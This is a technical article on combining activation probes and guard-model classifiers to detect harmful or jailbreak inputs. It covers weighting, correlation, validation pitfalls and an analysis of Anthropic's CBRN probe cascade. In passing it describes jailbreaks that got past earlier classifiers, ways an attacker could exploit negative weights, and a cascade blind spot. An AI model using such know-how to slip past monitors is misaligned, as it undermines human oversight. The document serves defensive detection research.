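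Averaging calibrated logits amounts to weighting the standardised scores by δ₁ and δ₂. Those weights would be best if the scores were uncorrelated. At ρ = 0.3 they give an AUROC of 0.940, almost the maximum, but at ρ = 0.6 they give 0.920, just below the better detector alone. *A ROAD to Classification in High Dimensional Space* (2010) describes the same weakness in classifiers that treat correlated features as independent, and their error rises as the correlation grows. Calibrating each detector separately can't fix this, because the right weights depend on ρ as well as on the separations.

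### Negative correlation and negative weights

Negative correlations help a great deal, because the noise in one score tends to cancel the noise in the other, but they are uncommon in practice. In 1964 William Cochran looked at 12 well-known examples of discriminant analysis and found that most of the correlations were positive. He concluded that one can usually drop a group of weak variables without harm, except for any that correlate negatively with most of the good ones. A probe and a guard trained on similar examples will probably correlate positively too, so a much weaker detector is unlikely to be worth adding.

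A moderate positive correlation between a probe and a guard reduces the gain from combining them if each detector's separate AUROC is held fixed. That is usually the relevant comparison, because one usually measures each detector's AUROC before considering the pair. *Impact of correlation of predictors on discrimination of risk models in development and external populations* seems to contradict this, as its simulations found that the combined AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.68 as the correlation between two predictors went from −0.2 to 0.4. But the simulations held fixed each predictor's effect after adjustment for the other, so a higher correlation also made each predictor better on its own.

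When ρ is above δ₂/δ₁, the best weight for the weaker score is negative. In the example, at ρ = 0.8 the weights are 0.8 and −0.1, and the AUROC rises from 0.921 to 0.922. At ρ = 0.95 it would reach 0.953. The weaker score then acts as a measure of the shared noise. If both detectors react to violent words and the weaker one reacts to little else, subtracting some of its score removes part of the effect of those words from the stronger detector's score.

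*Impact of Correlation on Predictive Ability of Biomarkers* (Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino, 2013) proves that zero correlation is often worse for discrimination than other values. But a safety system would struggle to use a gain that depends on giving the weaker detector a negative weight. For a given score from the stronger detector, the combined score would fall as the weaker detector's score rose, and an attacker could lower the combined score by adding alarming words that only the weaker detector reacts to.

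When two markers have the same correlation in both classes, the best AUROC from combining them is lowest at ρ = δ₂/δ₁, according to the formula in *Evaluating the role of correlation among markers in prediction models* (Sabroso-Lasa, Esteban and colleagues, 2026). This value is zero only if the weaker marker is useless on its own. For one of the paper's pairs, with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.70, it is 0.41. The formula therefore doesn't generally support the paper's claim that independence is the least favourable case when two markers differ in strength.

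### A weak score that helped

Circe is a practical example of a weak score improving a stronger one. It estimates whether a language model has answered a question correctly, using two scores from the model's internal states and one from its output. The output score, likelihood confidence, is high when the model assigned high probability to the words it wrote. Miao and colleagues tested the method on five models and six benchmarks, choosing the weights on separate development questions.

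| Model | Likelihood confidence alone | The two internal scores | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 62.9 | 65.3 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 60.3 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 53.8 | 68.9 | 70.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.2 | 70.1 | 72.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.4 | 69.7 | 72.1 |
| Average | 59.5 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

The numbers are AUROCs in percent, averaged over the benchmarks. On Llama3-8B, likelihood confidence was close to chance on its own but added 2 points. On Qwen2-7B, it was clearly better than chance but added less than 1 point. A score's AUROC is therefore a poor guide to how much it will add to another score.

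The average gain is slightly larger than the normal model predicts. Converting the average AUROCs of 59.5 and 68.9 into separations, and assuming uncorrelated scores, gives an AUROC of about 70.8 for the best combination, a point below the actual result. A small negative correlation would explain the difference, but so might non-normal scores or the averaging over 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The result shows that a weak output score can add to internal ones, but not that a guard model would add to a harm probe, since likelihood confidence measures something quite different from a guard's verdict.

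### Different correlations in the two classes

The correlation between two detectors' scores may differ between harmless inputs (ρ₀) and harmful ones (ρ₁). Sabroso-Lasa and colleagues derive the best AUROC for this case. With unit variances, it depends on the correlations only through their average, (ρ₀ + ρ₁)/2, so the conditions for a gain in AUROC still hold with ρ set to that average.

Detection at a low false positive rate is another matter. Take the same two detectors, with separations of 2 and 1.5, and equal weights:

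| ρ₀ (harmless) | ρ₁ (harmful) | AUROC | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.938 | 31.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.938 | 17.9% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.938 | 7.6% |

All three averages have the same AUROC, which is higher than the better detector's 0.921. But in the last row, the average catches about half as many attacks as the better detector alone (7.6% against 13.8%). When the detectors raise false alarms on the same harmless inputs, the averaged scores spread widely on harmless traffic, so the threshold has to go up to keep the false positive rate at 0.1%.

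One can adapt the condition for a gain to a particular threshold. If the better detector's threshold is c standard deviations above its harmless mean, adding a small amount of the weaker score raises the detection rate at the same false positive rate only if

δ₂ − ρ₁δ₁ > c(ρ₀ − ρ₁)

With equal correlations, this reduces to ρ < δ₂/δ₁. In the last row of the table, the left side of the general condition is 1.5 and the right side is 3.09 × 0.6 = 1.85, so even a small weight on the weaker detector makes detection worse. Extra correlation on harmless inputs matters more as the threshold gets stricter.

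When the correlations differ like this, usually no single set of weights is best at every false positive rate. Liu, Schisterman and Zhu (2004), in *On linear combinations of biomarkers to improve diagnostic accuracy*, point out that the weights with the highest AUROC may detect few cases in the range of false positive rates that matters, so they choose weights that maximise detection in that range. Their approach is more sensible for a system that will run at a 0.1% false positive rate, although estimating such weights takes a lot of harmless data.

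### Separate blind spots

The normal model treats harmful inputs as one group, but a detector may be good at catching one kind of attack and unable to detect another. Suppose half of all attacks are in a cipher that the guard can't read, and the other half use a framing that misleads the protected model and therefore its probe. Each detector has a separation of 4 on the attacks it can recognise and 0 on the rest, and the two detectors' noise is uncorrelated.

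| Method | AUROC | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 0.749 | 41% |
| Equal average | 0.977 | 40% |
| Flag if either one flags | – | 76% |

For the either-one rule, each detector has a threshold with a 0.05% false positive rate, so the combined rate is still about 0.1%. Averaging greatly improves the AUROC but catches slightly fewer attacks than one detector alone, because each attack here sets off only one detector and averaging lowers that detector's high score. No other positive weighting beats a single detector at this threshold either.

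Each detector tends to score low on the attacks where the other scores high, and across all the attacks their scores have a correlation of −0.8. The two detectors complement each other very well, but a weighted sum is the wrong way to combine them, even though the normal model would make a pair with this correlation look ideal for averaging.

Liu, Liu and Halabi, in *A min–max combination of biomarkers to improve diagnostic accuracy*, suggest a compromise, which is to take a weighted sum of the highest and the lowest score for each case. With two standardised scores, that is

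z_max + λ · z_min

With λ = 0, only the higher score counts, so the rule flags an input if either detector is above a common threshold. With λ = 1, the combined score is the sum of the two scores, which ranks inputs the same way as the equal average. A value in between still gives weight to agreement between the detectors, but a high score from one can be enough to flag an input. The drawback is that λ must also be chosen.

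### Skewed scores and heavy tails

Real scores are often skewed, especially those from a guard that gives most harmless inputs nearly the same low logit. Sabroso-Lasa and colleagues simulated pairs of markers with different amounts of skew. With mild skew, the results resembled the normal model. With strong skew among the positive cases, they found no clear relationship between the correlation and the gain. However, changing the correlation in those simulations also changed the second marker's AUROC, so the two effects are hard to separate. They also combined pairs of blood lipids from 44 cancer patients and 38 controls. The expected pattern was clear when the first lipid in the pair was less skewed but unclear when it was very skewed, although the estimates are noisy with so few people.

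Even when both conditions hold, heavy tails can sharply reduce detection at low false positive rates. *On the Optimal Combination of Elliptically Distributed Biomarkers to Improve Diagnostic Accuracy* extends Su and Liu's formula to elliptical distributions, a family that includes bell curves with heavier tails than the normal. If both classes have the same shape and correlation, a combination with a larger separation still catches more attacks at every false positive rate. But heavy tails make the threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate much higher. Suppose the two scores jointly follow a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, and still have separations of 2 and 1.5 standard deviations and a correlation of 0.3. At that rate, the better detector catches 1.1% of attacks, compared with 13.8% under a normal distribution, and the equal average catches 1.4%, compared with 17.9%.

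## Choosing the weight on validation data

The best weight depends on how well each detector separates the classes and how strongly their scores correlate. A developer doesn't know these quantities in advance, but can estimate them from labelled examples or search directly for the α that works best on a validation set. Either way, the chosen weight partly fits chance features of the examples used to choose it, so it performs better on them than it will on new traffic.

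### A grid over α

The most direct method is to try many weights. The developer runs both detectors on the validation set, standardises the scores, and lists candidate values of α, such as 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. For each value, the developer computes the ensemble score of every validation input and measures how well these scores separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. The grid includes the guard alone (α = 0) and the probe alone (α = 1), so it can also show that one detector is enough.

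AUROC is a convenient measure because comparing every harmful input with every harmless one makes it fairly stable. Counting the harmful inputs missed at a fixed false positive rate is closer to what a safety system needs. However, the spread of the averaged score changes with α, so the developer has to reset the threshold for each α. Using a single threshold would favor the weights that flag the most traffic.

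A fine grid of weights is rarely necessary. For the earlier pair of detectors (normal scores, separations of 2 and 1.5, ρ = 0.3), giving the better detector anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8 of the total weight keeps the AUROC within 0.005 of the maximum. Weights chosen on two different validation sets could easily be quite different and still perform almost equally well.

The Circe method shows the same pattern. Miao and colleagues put a fifth of each benchmark's questions into a development set and tried every combination of three weights in steps of 0.01, which makes 5,151 combinations. For each subject area they kept the combination that beat the strongest rival method most often, over five models and three metrics. The weight on one of the internal scores, which measures how consistently the model's components interact, came out at 0.07 for reasoning questions and 0.76 for knowledge questions.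 Yet AUROC changed smoothly with the weights, and in three of the four areas it stayed close to its maximum over a wide range of splits between the two internal scores, as long as likelihood confidence had a small weight. Most of the variation in the chosen weights therefore says little about how useful each score is. (In the knowledge area it does say something, because AUROC there rose steadily as weight moved to the consistency score.)

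### Weights from each detector's accuracy

Some developers avoid the search by weighting each detector by its own validation accuracy. With AUROC, the probe's weight is

α = AUROC_probe / (AUROC_probe + AUROC_guard)

The formula would give 35% of the weight to a useless detector, with an AUROC of 0.5, when it is paired with one at 0.921. For the two detectors above, with AUROCs of 0.921 and 0.856, the formula gives the better one 52%, barely different from equal weighting. Subtracting 0.5 from each AUROC first gives a useless detector no weight and raises the better detector's share to 54%.

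The formula also leaves out ρ, which is a larger problem and one that no adjustment of this kind can fix. With those same two AUROCs, the best share for the better detector rises from 0.57 to 1.00 as ρ goes from 0 to 0.8, but a formula that uses only the two AUROCs gives the same share for every ρ.

The Circe results show the problem in practice. Miao and colleagues removed each of the three scores in turn and measured the drop in average AUROC:

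| Score | AUROC alone | Drop when removed from the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Component interaction consistency | 65.9 | 2.1 |
| Representation geometry | 66.2 | 2.6 |
| Likelihood confidence | 59.5 | 2.9 |

The weakest score alone was the one whose removal cost the most. Accuracy-based weighting would have given it the least influence.

F1 is a worse basis for weights than AUROC because it also depends on the threshold. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* compares guard models with a simple probe at judging whether a described case breaks a regulation, a task the guards were not trained for. Qwen3Guard's AUROC was 0.908, not far below the probe's 0.952. But its built-in threshold was set for harmful content and caught few violations, so its F1 was 0.158, against 0.897 for the probe. Weights proportional to F1 would give the probe 85% of the total. When the researchers reset the guard's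 threshold on compliance data, its F1 rose to 0.804, so the same rule would give the probe 53%, even though the guard's ranking of the cases had not changed.

### Logistic regression on the two scores

A third method, called stacking, trains a small model on the detectors' outputs. The usual choice is logistic regression with two inputs:

log-odds of harm = b₀ + b₁ · z_probe + b₂ · z_guard

Fitting it means finding the values of b₀, b₁ and b₂ that make the true validation labels most probable. The weight is then α = b₁/(b₁ + b₂). The intercept b₀ does not affect the ranking.

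Because the regression fits both coefficients together, it accounts for the correlation between the scores. If the guard's score mostly repeats information in the probe's score, the guard's coefficient b₂ shrinks. In the normal model with equal variances and correlations, the fitted coefficients approach the best possible weights as the validation set grows. The coefficients also adjust for differences in scale, so the scores don't need standardising first.

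The regression can give the weaker detector a negative coefficient, and should do so when ρ is above δ₂/δ₁. An attacker could exploit a negative coefficient, so a cautious developer restricts both coefficients to zero or more. The regression then drops the weaker detector whenever its coefficient would otherwise be negative.

Stacking can choose poor weights for strict thresholds. The regression is fit to the labels of all the validation inputs, and most of those score far from the threshold for a 0.1% false positive rate. If the two detectors are more correlated on harmless inputs than on harmful ones, or if one of them occasionally gives harmless inputs very high scores, the weights that fit the whole set best can perform poorly at that threshold. A grid search that counts misses compares weights at the threshold itself, but the comparison depends on far fewer examples.

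As with calibration maps, the regression must use scores from examples that the probe was not trained on. When labelled data are scarce, one can split the training data into five parts, train a probe on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every part has been scored. One can then fit the regression to those scores and train the final probe on all the data. This precaution is harder to apply to a downloaded guard, because its developers may have trained it on public prompts that are also in the validation set.

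### Simple averages in economic forecasting

Economists have been combining forecasts since the 1960s and have run into the same choice. In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), John Bates and Clive Granger combined two forecasts of airline passenger numbers and worked out the weight that minimises the variance of the combined error. If the forecasts are unbiased, with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² and a correlation r between the errors, the weight on the first is

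(σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

The best weight for combining two forecasts, like the best weight for two detectors, depends on the accuracy of each and the correlation between them. Forecasters have to estimate all three quantities from past errors, and simple averages have repeatedly matched or beaten the "optimal" combinations. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle.

Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis, in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2009), attribute the puzzle to error in estimating the weights. If the true best weights are close to equal, a simple average loses very little accuracy, whereas estimated weights add noise to every forecast. If weights are estimated, Smith and Wallis recommend ignoring the correlations and using only each forecast's own error variance. This advice can be consistent with the case against accuracy-based weights.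 Ignoring the correlations makes the weights biased but more stable, and with little data the bias can add less error than the noise from estimating the correlations would.

Claeskens, Magnus, Vasnev and Wang (2016), in *The Forecast Combination Puzzle: A Simple Theoretical Explanation*, point out that the usual optimality proof treats the weights as fixed, but estimated weights are random. With random weights, the combined forecast can be biased even if the original forecasts are not, and its variance is larger than with fixed weights. It is not guaranteed to beat equal weights or even the original forecasts.

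How far does this carry over to detectors? For normal scores one can work out a rough answer. If a developer estimates the means, variances and correlation from N labelled examples, half of them harmful, the resulting weights fall short of the best separation D by about

D · (1 + 4/D²) / (2N)

on average. This is a standard large-sample approximation for Fisher's discriminant. With separations of 2 and 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, the shortfall is about 2/N. Equal weights have a fixed shortfall of 0.04, so the estimated weights do better once N is above about 50. With 1,000 examples, the cost of estimation is only 0.002.

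That is a much smaller obstacle than the one economists face. They may have only a few dozen past quarters of data, and ten forecasts have 45 correlations between them, while two detectors have one. A developer choosing a single α by AUROC on thousands of labelled exchanges has little reason to worry about estimation error. The forecasting evidence is more relevant when there are only dozens of harmful examples, or when only a handful of examples affect the result, as happens at strict thresholds. It is also more relevant when the two detectors are about equally good, or when the validation attacks differ from those in deployment, since the formula assumes they don't.

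One compromise is to estimate α and then move it toward 0.5, further when the validation set is smaller. Another is to keep equal weights unless a different α performs better on validation data by more than the uncertainty in the difference.

### Ten inputs decide the threshold

With 10,000 harmless validation inputs and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold depends only on the ten highest-scoring inputs. If three of those ten are drafts of the same crime novel, the threshold could be too high for typical traffic.

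Even if the inputs are a random sample, the true false positive rate at that threshold has a 95% range of about 0.05% to 0.17%. Across that range, the equal average of the same two detectors at ρ = 0.3 would catch between 13% and 22% of attacks. Switching from equal to ideal weights would raise the detection rate by only about one percentage point.

The comparison between two values of α is less noisy than these ranges suggest, because both values use the same inputs and neighbouring values have mostly the same top ten. But different inputs enter the top ten as α moves across the grid, and the selected α tends to be one that happens to push a few troublesome inputs out. Suppose the guard raises four odd false alarms in the pool. Shifting a little weight to the probe drops them below the threshold, the threshold falls, and recall jumps. The developer can't tell from four inputs whether the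 guard often makes such errors.

The number of harmful examples matters too. With 200 harmful examples and a recall of 18%, the ensemble catches 36, with a standard error of about 5. A one-point gain in recall is two more examples caught, which is smaller than that standard error.

One remedy is to choose α at a looser false positive rate, such as 1%, where 100 inputs lie above the threshold instead of ten, and then set the final threshold at 0.1% on a larger pool. This assumes that the same weight works at both rates, which is true in the normal model with equal correlations but may fail with real scores, especially if one detector has a long tail of false alarms. It is better to use more harmless data, which a company with real traffic can usually collect easily. In a pool of 1,000,000 exchanges, 1,000 lie above the 0.1% threshold. Some of these will be real attacks, so someone has to read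 the highest-scoring exchanges before treating them all as harmless.

### Separate data for each choice

Every choice made on a set of examples makes the results on that set too optimistic. A clean experiment therefore needs separate data for training the probe, choosing the layer and the weight, setting the threshold, and running the final test. Picking α on the test set, as Cunningham and colleagues did, overstates the gain by an unknown amount. The error may be small for a single α, but checking that requires new data.

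*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* uses this scheme for a single probe. In each of 20 regulatory domains, the researchers train the probe on 40% of the labelled pairs, choose its layer on 20%, set the threshold on another 20%, and test once on the last 20%. For an ensemble, they could choose α on the same 20% as the layer, provided that they don't use the threshold or test set for either choice.

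Related items have to stay in the same split. A harmful-prompt dataset may contain ten paraphrases of one request, or one jailbreak template wrapped around a hundred requests. If some of these are in the training data and others in the test data, the test measures memorization as well as detection. The compliance study kept pairs with shared text in the same split, but 68% of its test cases still cited a rule that also appeared in training. Dropping those cases hardly changed the average AUROC (0.956 before, 0.962 after), although in one domain AUROC fell from 0.909 to 0.731, with only 31 cases left.

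Splitting the data four ways leaves each part small, and nested cross-validation uses the data more fully. The researcher divides the examples into, say, five folds, makes every choice from scratch on four of them, applies the result to the fifth, and repeats this with each fold held out in turn. Because the choices can differ from fold to fold, the final figure measures the whole selection procedure.

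Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, give a good example, though their signals are not a probe and a guard model. They studied a method that translates a model's activations into written explanations, one token at a time. Explaining every token takes a lot of compute, so they tested 13 signals that take less, computed from the model's predictions, attention and activations. The aim was to predict which tokens would have explanations relevant to a threat, such as an instruction hidden in a document. They replaced each signal by its rank and averaged every pair at three weights (0.25, 0.50 and 0.75), which gave 234 weighted pairs, or 247 candidates with the single signals included.

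They divided the data into five folds, keeping each transcript within one fold. In each round, they used only the training folds to recompute the ranks and the direction of each signal, and to choose the best pair with its weights and the best single signal. They then compared the chosen pair with the chosen single signal on the held-out transcripts. The pair had the higher AUROC in all 14 combinations of model and dataset, by 0.0048 to 0.1941, and the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero in 13 of them. The chosen pair matched the one selected on the full data in all 70 rounds, and the weights matched in 68. The chosen weights were equal in 11 of the 14 cases, which fits the forecasting evidence, although the only alternatives were 0.25 and 0.75.

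There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the gains. First, Torrielli and colleagues chose candidates by AUROC over all tokens pooled but measured the gain by AUROC within each transcript. One single signal had a pooled AUROC of 0.717 on a dataset of lying and honest replies but a within-transcript AUROC of only 0.510, so part of the pair's advantage may come from comparing it with a weak single signal. Second, held-out transcripts test whether a choice works on new text, but not whether it works on a new model. When the researchers chose the pair on some models and applied it to another, the gains shrank to an average of 0.146 and 0.062 on two datasets and 0.014 on a third. On the fourth, the pair did worse than the single signal by 0.075.

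### What a search gains without any skill

Suppose 20 candidate ensembles all have the same true AUROC, and the validation set measures each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.007, roughly what 500 harmful and 500 harmless examples would give. The highest of the 20 measured AUROCs will be above the true value by 0.013 on average. For the two detectors in the running example, the real gain from equal averaging is only 0.017. Candidates measured on the same examples have correlated errors, which makes the bias smaller, but a search can also include far more candidates, such as the 3,780 combinations of 36 layers, five guards and 21 values of α.

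Fresh test data remove this bias but not a second effect of searching, which *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* measures with a "budget-matched null". The researchers replaced the trained probe with a random direction and ran the same search, choosing whichever of 17 layers gave the best AUROC on the validation data. Across 200 random directions, the average AUROC on the test data was 0.71, compared with an expected value of about 0.5.

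This happens because, in each layer, a random direction almost always points slightly towards or away from the harmful class by chance. Choosing the layer on validation data finds one where the direction points towards the harmful class, and since this relation is real, it carries over to the test data. Searching a larger set of options finds a stronger chance relation, and random directions then reached 0.77.

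The trained probe in that study had an AUROC of 0.952, which is less impressive next to 0.71 than next to 0.5. In two other settings, detecting true statements and positive film reviews, the same kind of search raised the AUROC of random directions to between 0.50 and 0.65, compared with 0.49 to 0.51 without a search. The effect did not fade with more data, and the AUROC on the film reviews was still 0.586 with 2,000 pairs. Because the size of the effect varies so much, each search needs its own null value rather than one taken from another study.

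To test whether an ensemble's gain depends on what the probe learned, the developer replaces the trained probe with a random direction, searches the same layers, guards and values of α, and records the gain over the best guard on the test data. Repeating this with a few hundred random directions gives a range of gains to compare with the trained probe's. If random directions often do as well, training the probe has added nothing beyond what a random direction provides, even if the ensemble does improve on the guard.

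Shuffling the probe's scores among the inputs destroys any relation to the label, so a gain on the validation set can only come from the search over weights. Shuffled scores should not help on fresh test data.

The developer should tune the single detectors as thoroughly as the ensemble. If the developer tried 36 layers for the ensemble, the probe alone should also use its best layer, and if the developer tried several guards or prompt templates, the guard alone should use the best of those. The best single detector should also be chosen on validation data. Choosing it on the test set unfairly favors the single detector, while the ensemble benefits unfairly if the developer picks a convenient one beforehand.

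Simple baselines belong in the comparison as well, because an ensemble can beat both of its components and still lose to a simpler method. The compliance researchers decided in advance that their probe had to beat the strongest of several trivial methods, by more than chance, in at least 12 of 20 domains, and it did so in 11. In 14 domains, the strongest trivial method was a direction trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. A bug had left that method out of an earlier calculation, in which the probe had passed with 13 domains. Torrielli and colleagues similarly found that a ranking based only on a token's position in the chat format usually selected more relevant tokens than their chosen pairs did.

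### Testing the difference

Once the weight and thresholds are fixed, the test is whether the ensemble catches more attacks than the best single detector on the same test inputs. In an invented example, the guard alone catches 600 of 1,000 harmful exchanges and the ensemble catches 630, including 50 that the guard missed. The ensemble also misses 20 that the guard caught.

The gain of 3.0 points has a standard error of 0.8 points and a 95% interval from about 1.4 to 4.6. The two detectors were tested on the same exchanges and agree on 930 of them, so only the other 70 contribute to the difference. If the results came from separate samples, the standard error would be 2.2 points and the gain could easily be luck.

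A paired bootstrap does the same for any measure, including AUROC. The developer samples the original test set with replacement to make a new one of the same size, computes both detectors' results on it and records the difference. After 2,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences is the interval. Related exchanges should be drawn together as a group. If the 1,000 exchanges come from only 40 jailbreak templates, the developer should draw whole templates, which will probably make the interval much wider. To include the uncertainty in the thresholds, the developer also redraws the harmless pool each time and resets both thresholds on it. The developer should also report the false positive rates on the test data.

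For AUROC, many researchers use the DeLong test, which assumes that the difference between two AUROCs is roughly normal. This assumption fails for nested models, where one model is a special case of the other, as the guard alone is of the stacked model when b₁ = 0. If the probe adds nothing, the fitted b₁ is close to zero, both models rank the inputs almost identically, and the difference is no longer normally distributed. *Misuse of DeLong Test to Compare AUCs for Nested Models* (Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino, 2012) showed that when researchers fit and test the models on the same data, the test becomes too conservative and misses small or moderate real improvements. The paper recommends first testing whether the new predictor's coefficient differs from zero and, if it does, reporting the change in AUROC with a confidence interval.

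If the developer fixes α on separate data, the problem mostly goes away, because the test then compares two fixed scores. The coefficient test can still be useful, but it is easy to read too much into a positive result. With 100,000 labelled exchanges, b₁ can be clearly above zero even when the probe adds only a few detections at the threshold the system will use.

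## Anthropic's probe and classifier ensemble

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic ran the main published test of averaging a probe's score with a guard model's. They compared this combination with each detector alone and with an average of two guard models, then built a production system based on the probe and guard model combination. Their work covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

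### Why Anthropic wanted a probe

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, were a pair of guard models, one for prompts and one for replies. Anthropic trained them on synthetic conversations generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what Claude may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these guards cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to compute costs. Attackers later got past them by scattering pieces of a harmful question through a file of code and having Claude reassemble the question, or by getting Claude to answer in riddles. These attacks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another.

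A guard that judges the prompt and reply together resists these attacks better, but Anthropic's version used 50% more compute than the original pair. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a cascade of two such guards. An extra-small guard checks every exchange, and a small guard, about three times its size, rechecks the roughly 10% that look suspicious. The extra-small guard accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute because it ran on every exchange. A probe could do that first check with almost no extra compute.

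### Training the probe on whole exchanges

The probe is linear and takes the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 as input. It outputs a logit at each token, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may open with hundreds of harmless tokens, and ordinary training would raise the scores on those tokens too. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to address this.

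The first is smoothing. During training, they average the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens. If one token has a logit of 20 and its 15 neighbours have −4, the average is −2.5, so an isolated spike does not make the exchange look harmful. (In use, the exponential moving average does the same job and needs only one stored number.)

The other change is to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The error at each position t gets a weight that grows exponentially with the smoothed logit z̄ there:

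w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s / τ)

The sum runs over all positions, and τ, which sets how sharply the weights favour high scores, is 1. In an exchange with smoothed logits of −4, −3, 0 and 5 at four positions, the last position gets 99.3% of the weight and the first gets about 0.01%. If the exchange is harmful, the low scores at the start add almost nothing to the loss, so the probe can still score a harmless opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and training pushes it down strongly because it gets nearly all the weight. This weighting suits a streaming system, in which a single flag stops the reply.

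Anthropic used probabilities from another guard, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 itself, as labels, although plain yes-or-no labels worked about as well. A quarter of the training data was enough. With all layers, the attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4% on stored jailbreaks. Using fewer layers, or leaving out either the smoothing or the weighting, made the probe worse.

### The test on stored jailbreaks

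The stored jailbreaks are about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers (people paid to attack the system and report what works) tried to get CBRN information. Cunningham and colleagues kept only exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used to train a classifier. A language model graded each reply against a list of details that a harmful answer would contain. An attack counted as successful if the reply was harmful and the detector never flagged it. A flag on the last line of a reply therefore counts as a successful defence, even though the attacker could already have read the rest. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underestimate the attack success rate.

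Anthropic tested three detectors: the probe, the small guard (fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5) and the extra-small guard (fine-tuned from an internal model). For each pair of detectors, it took a weighted average of their logits. Each detector and each average had a threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat.

The probe alone did better than the extra-small guard and almost as well as the small one. Averaging the probe and the small guard gave the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either detector alone. Averaging the two guards gave only a modest improvement over using one, and it takes more compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues show these comparisons in a chart but don't quantify the gain in the text.

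They attribute the result to the probe using different information from the guards, citing a rank correlation as support. But the probe is also a better detector than the extra-small guard, and a better partner improves an average even if the correlation is the same. To see how much this can matter under the normal model, suppose the small guard has a separation of 5.3, so that it misses 1.4% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and both possible partners have a correlation of 0.5 with it.

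| Partner | Partner's separation | Partner alone misses | Equal average misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly as good as the small guard | 5.2 | 1.7% | 0.15% |
| Clearly weaker | 4.7 | 5.4% | 0.37% |

These separations are invented, but they give a pattern that resembles Anthropic's result, with neither partner more complementary than the other. A test of whether the probe adds something a guard can't should include a guard exactly as accurate as the probe.

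The gain might also come from adding a more capable model to the pair, whether through its activations or its verdicts. The probe reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4, while the small guard started from Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's line of smaller models. Anthropic already had a guard fine-tuned from Sonnet 4, which labelled the probe's training data. Averaging that guard with the small one would have helped to show whether the gain comes from the more capable model or from using a probe. This matters less to a developer deciding what to run, because the probe adds almost no compute and a second guard the size of Sonnet 4 would be very expensive to run.

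Setting thresholds on WildChat weakens the comparison. At the same 0.1% flag rate on WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guards did. General conversations contain little laboratory chemistry, so two detectors with equal rates there can have quite different rates among chemistry students. An average that gives the probe half the weight may also flag more harmless scientific requests, but Cunningham and colleagues report no separate figure for it. The ensemble could therefore have achieved part of its gain by flagging more of these requests.

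### How much tuning α helped

Cunningham and colleagues chose α on the test set, separately for each pair, but this probably biased the results only slightly. An appendix plots the attack success rate against α for all three pairs, and they describe equal weighting as close to optimal for both pairs that include the probe. If they had fixed α at 0.5 in advance, the result for the probe and the small guard would have been nearly the same.

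Tuning is also a poor explanation for why that pair beat the two guards. The pair of guards had its own tuned α, and unequal weights could probably help it more because its members differ more in accuracy.

We can't tell from the good performance of equal weights whether the detectors are complementary. When two detectors have the same separation, the best weights in the normal model are equal at any correlation below 1. The probe and the small guard were about equally accurate, so we would expect the best weight to be near 0.5 (provided their logits are on similar scales) even if they provided mostly the same information.

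The curve is based on a modest number of successful attacks. If the attack success rate is a share of all 7,000 exchanges, the probe's 1.4% is about 100 attacks, and the best ensemble let through fewer. Many of these may be variations on one red-teamer's idea. Small differences between neighbouring values of α could therefore easily be due to chance, though a large gap between the ensemble and the probe or classifier alone is less likely to be.

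The probe's design is a less obvious source of bias. Cunningham and colleagues also compared loss functions, numbers of layers and window sizes on stored jailbreaks, and the 16-token window they adopted was about the best in that comparison. If they used these comparisons to choose the design, the probe had an advantage over the guards on this test set, and fixing α at 0.5 would not remove it.

### The deployed cascade

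The production system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its probe uses that model's activations instead of Sonnet 4's. When the probe's score passes its threshold, the system calls a guard fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 and computes

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_guard

Cunningham and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.55, but it is so close to equal weighting that it probably makes little difference. About 5.5% of traffic reaches the guard. In the earlier test on CBRN exchanges, a cascade of this kind outperformed the small guard alone with a hundredth of the compute.

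The cascade can give a different answer from a plain average of the two scores. In this invented example, the system calls the guard when the probe's logit is above −1 and blocks the exchange when the final score is above 1.

| Exchange | Probe's logit | Guard's logit, if run | Weighted average | Outcome in the cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −3.0 | −0.25 | guard runs, exchange passes |
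| B | −0.5 | 6.0 | 2.43 | guard runs, system blocks |
| C | −1.5 | 8.0 | 2.78 | guard never runs, exchange passes |

The probe scored C too low to trigger the guard, so the two scores were never averaged. If the guard had run, it would have scored C higher than B, and the average would have been well above the threshold.

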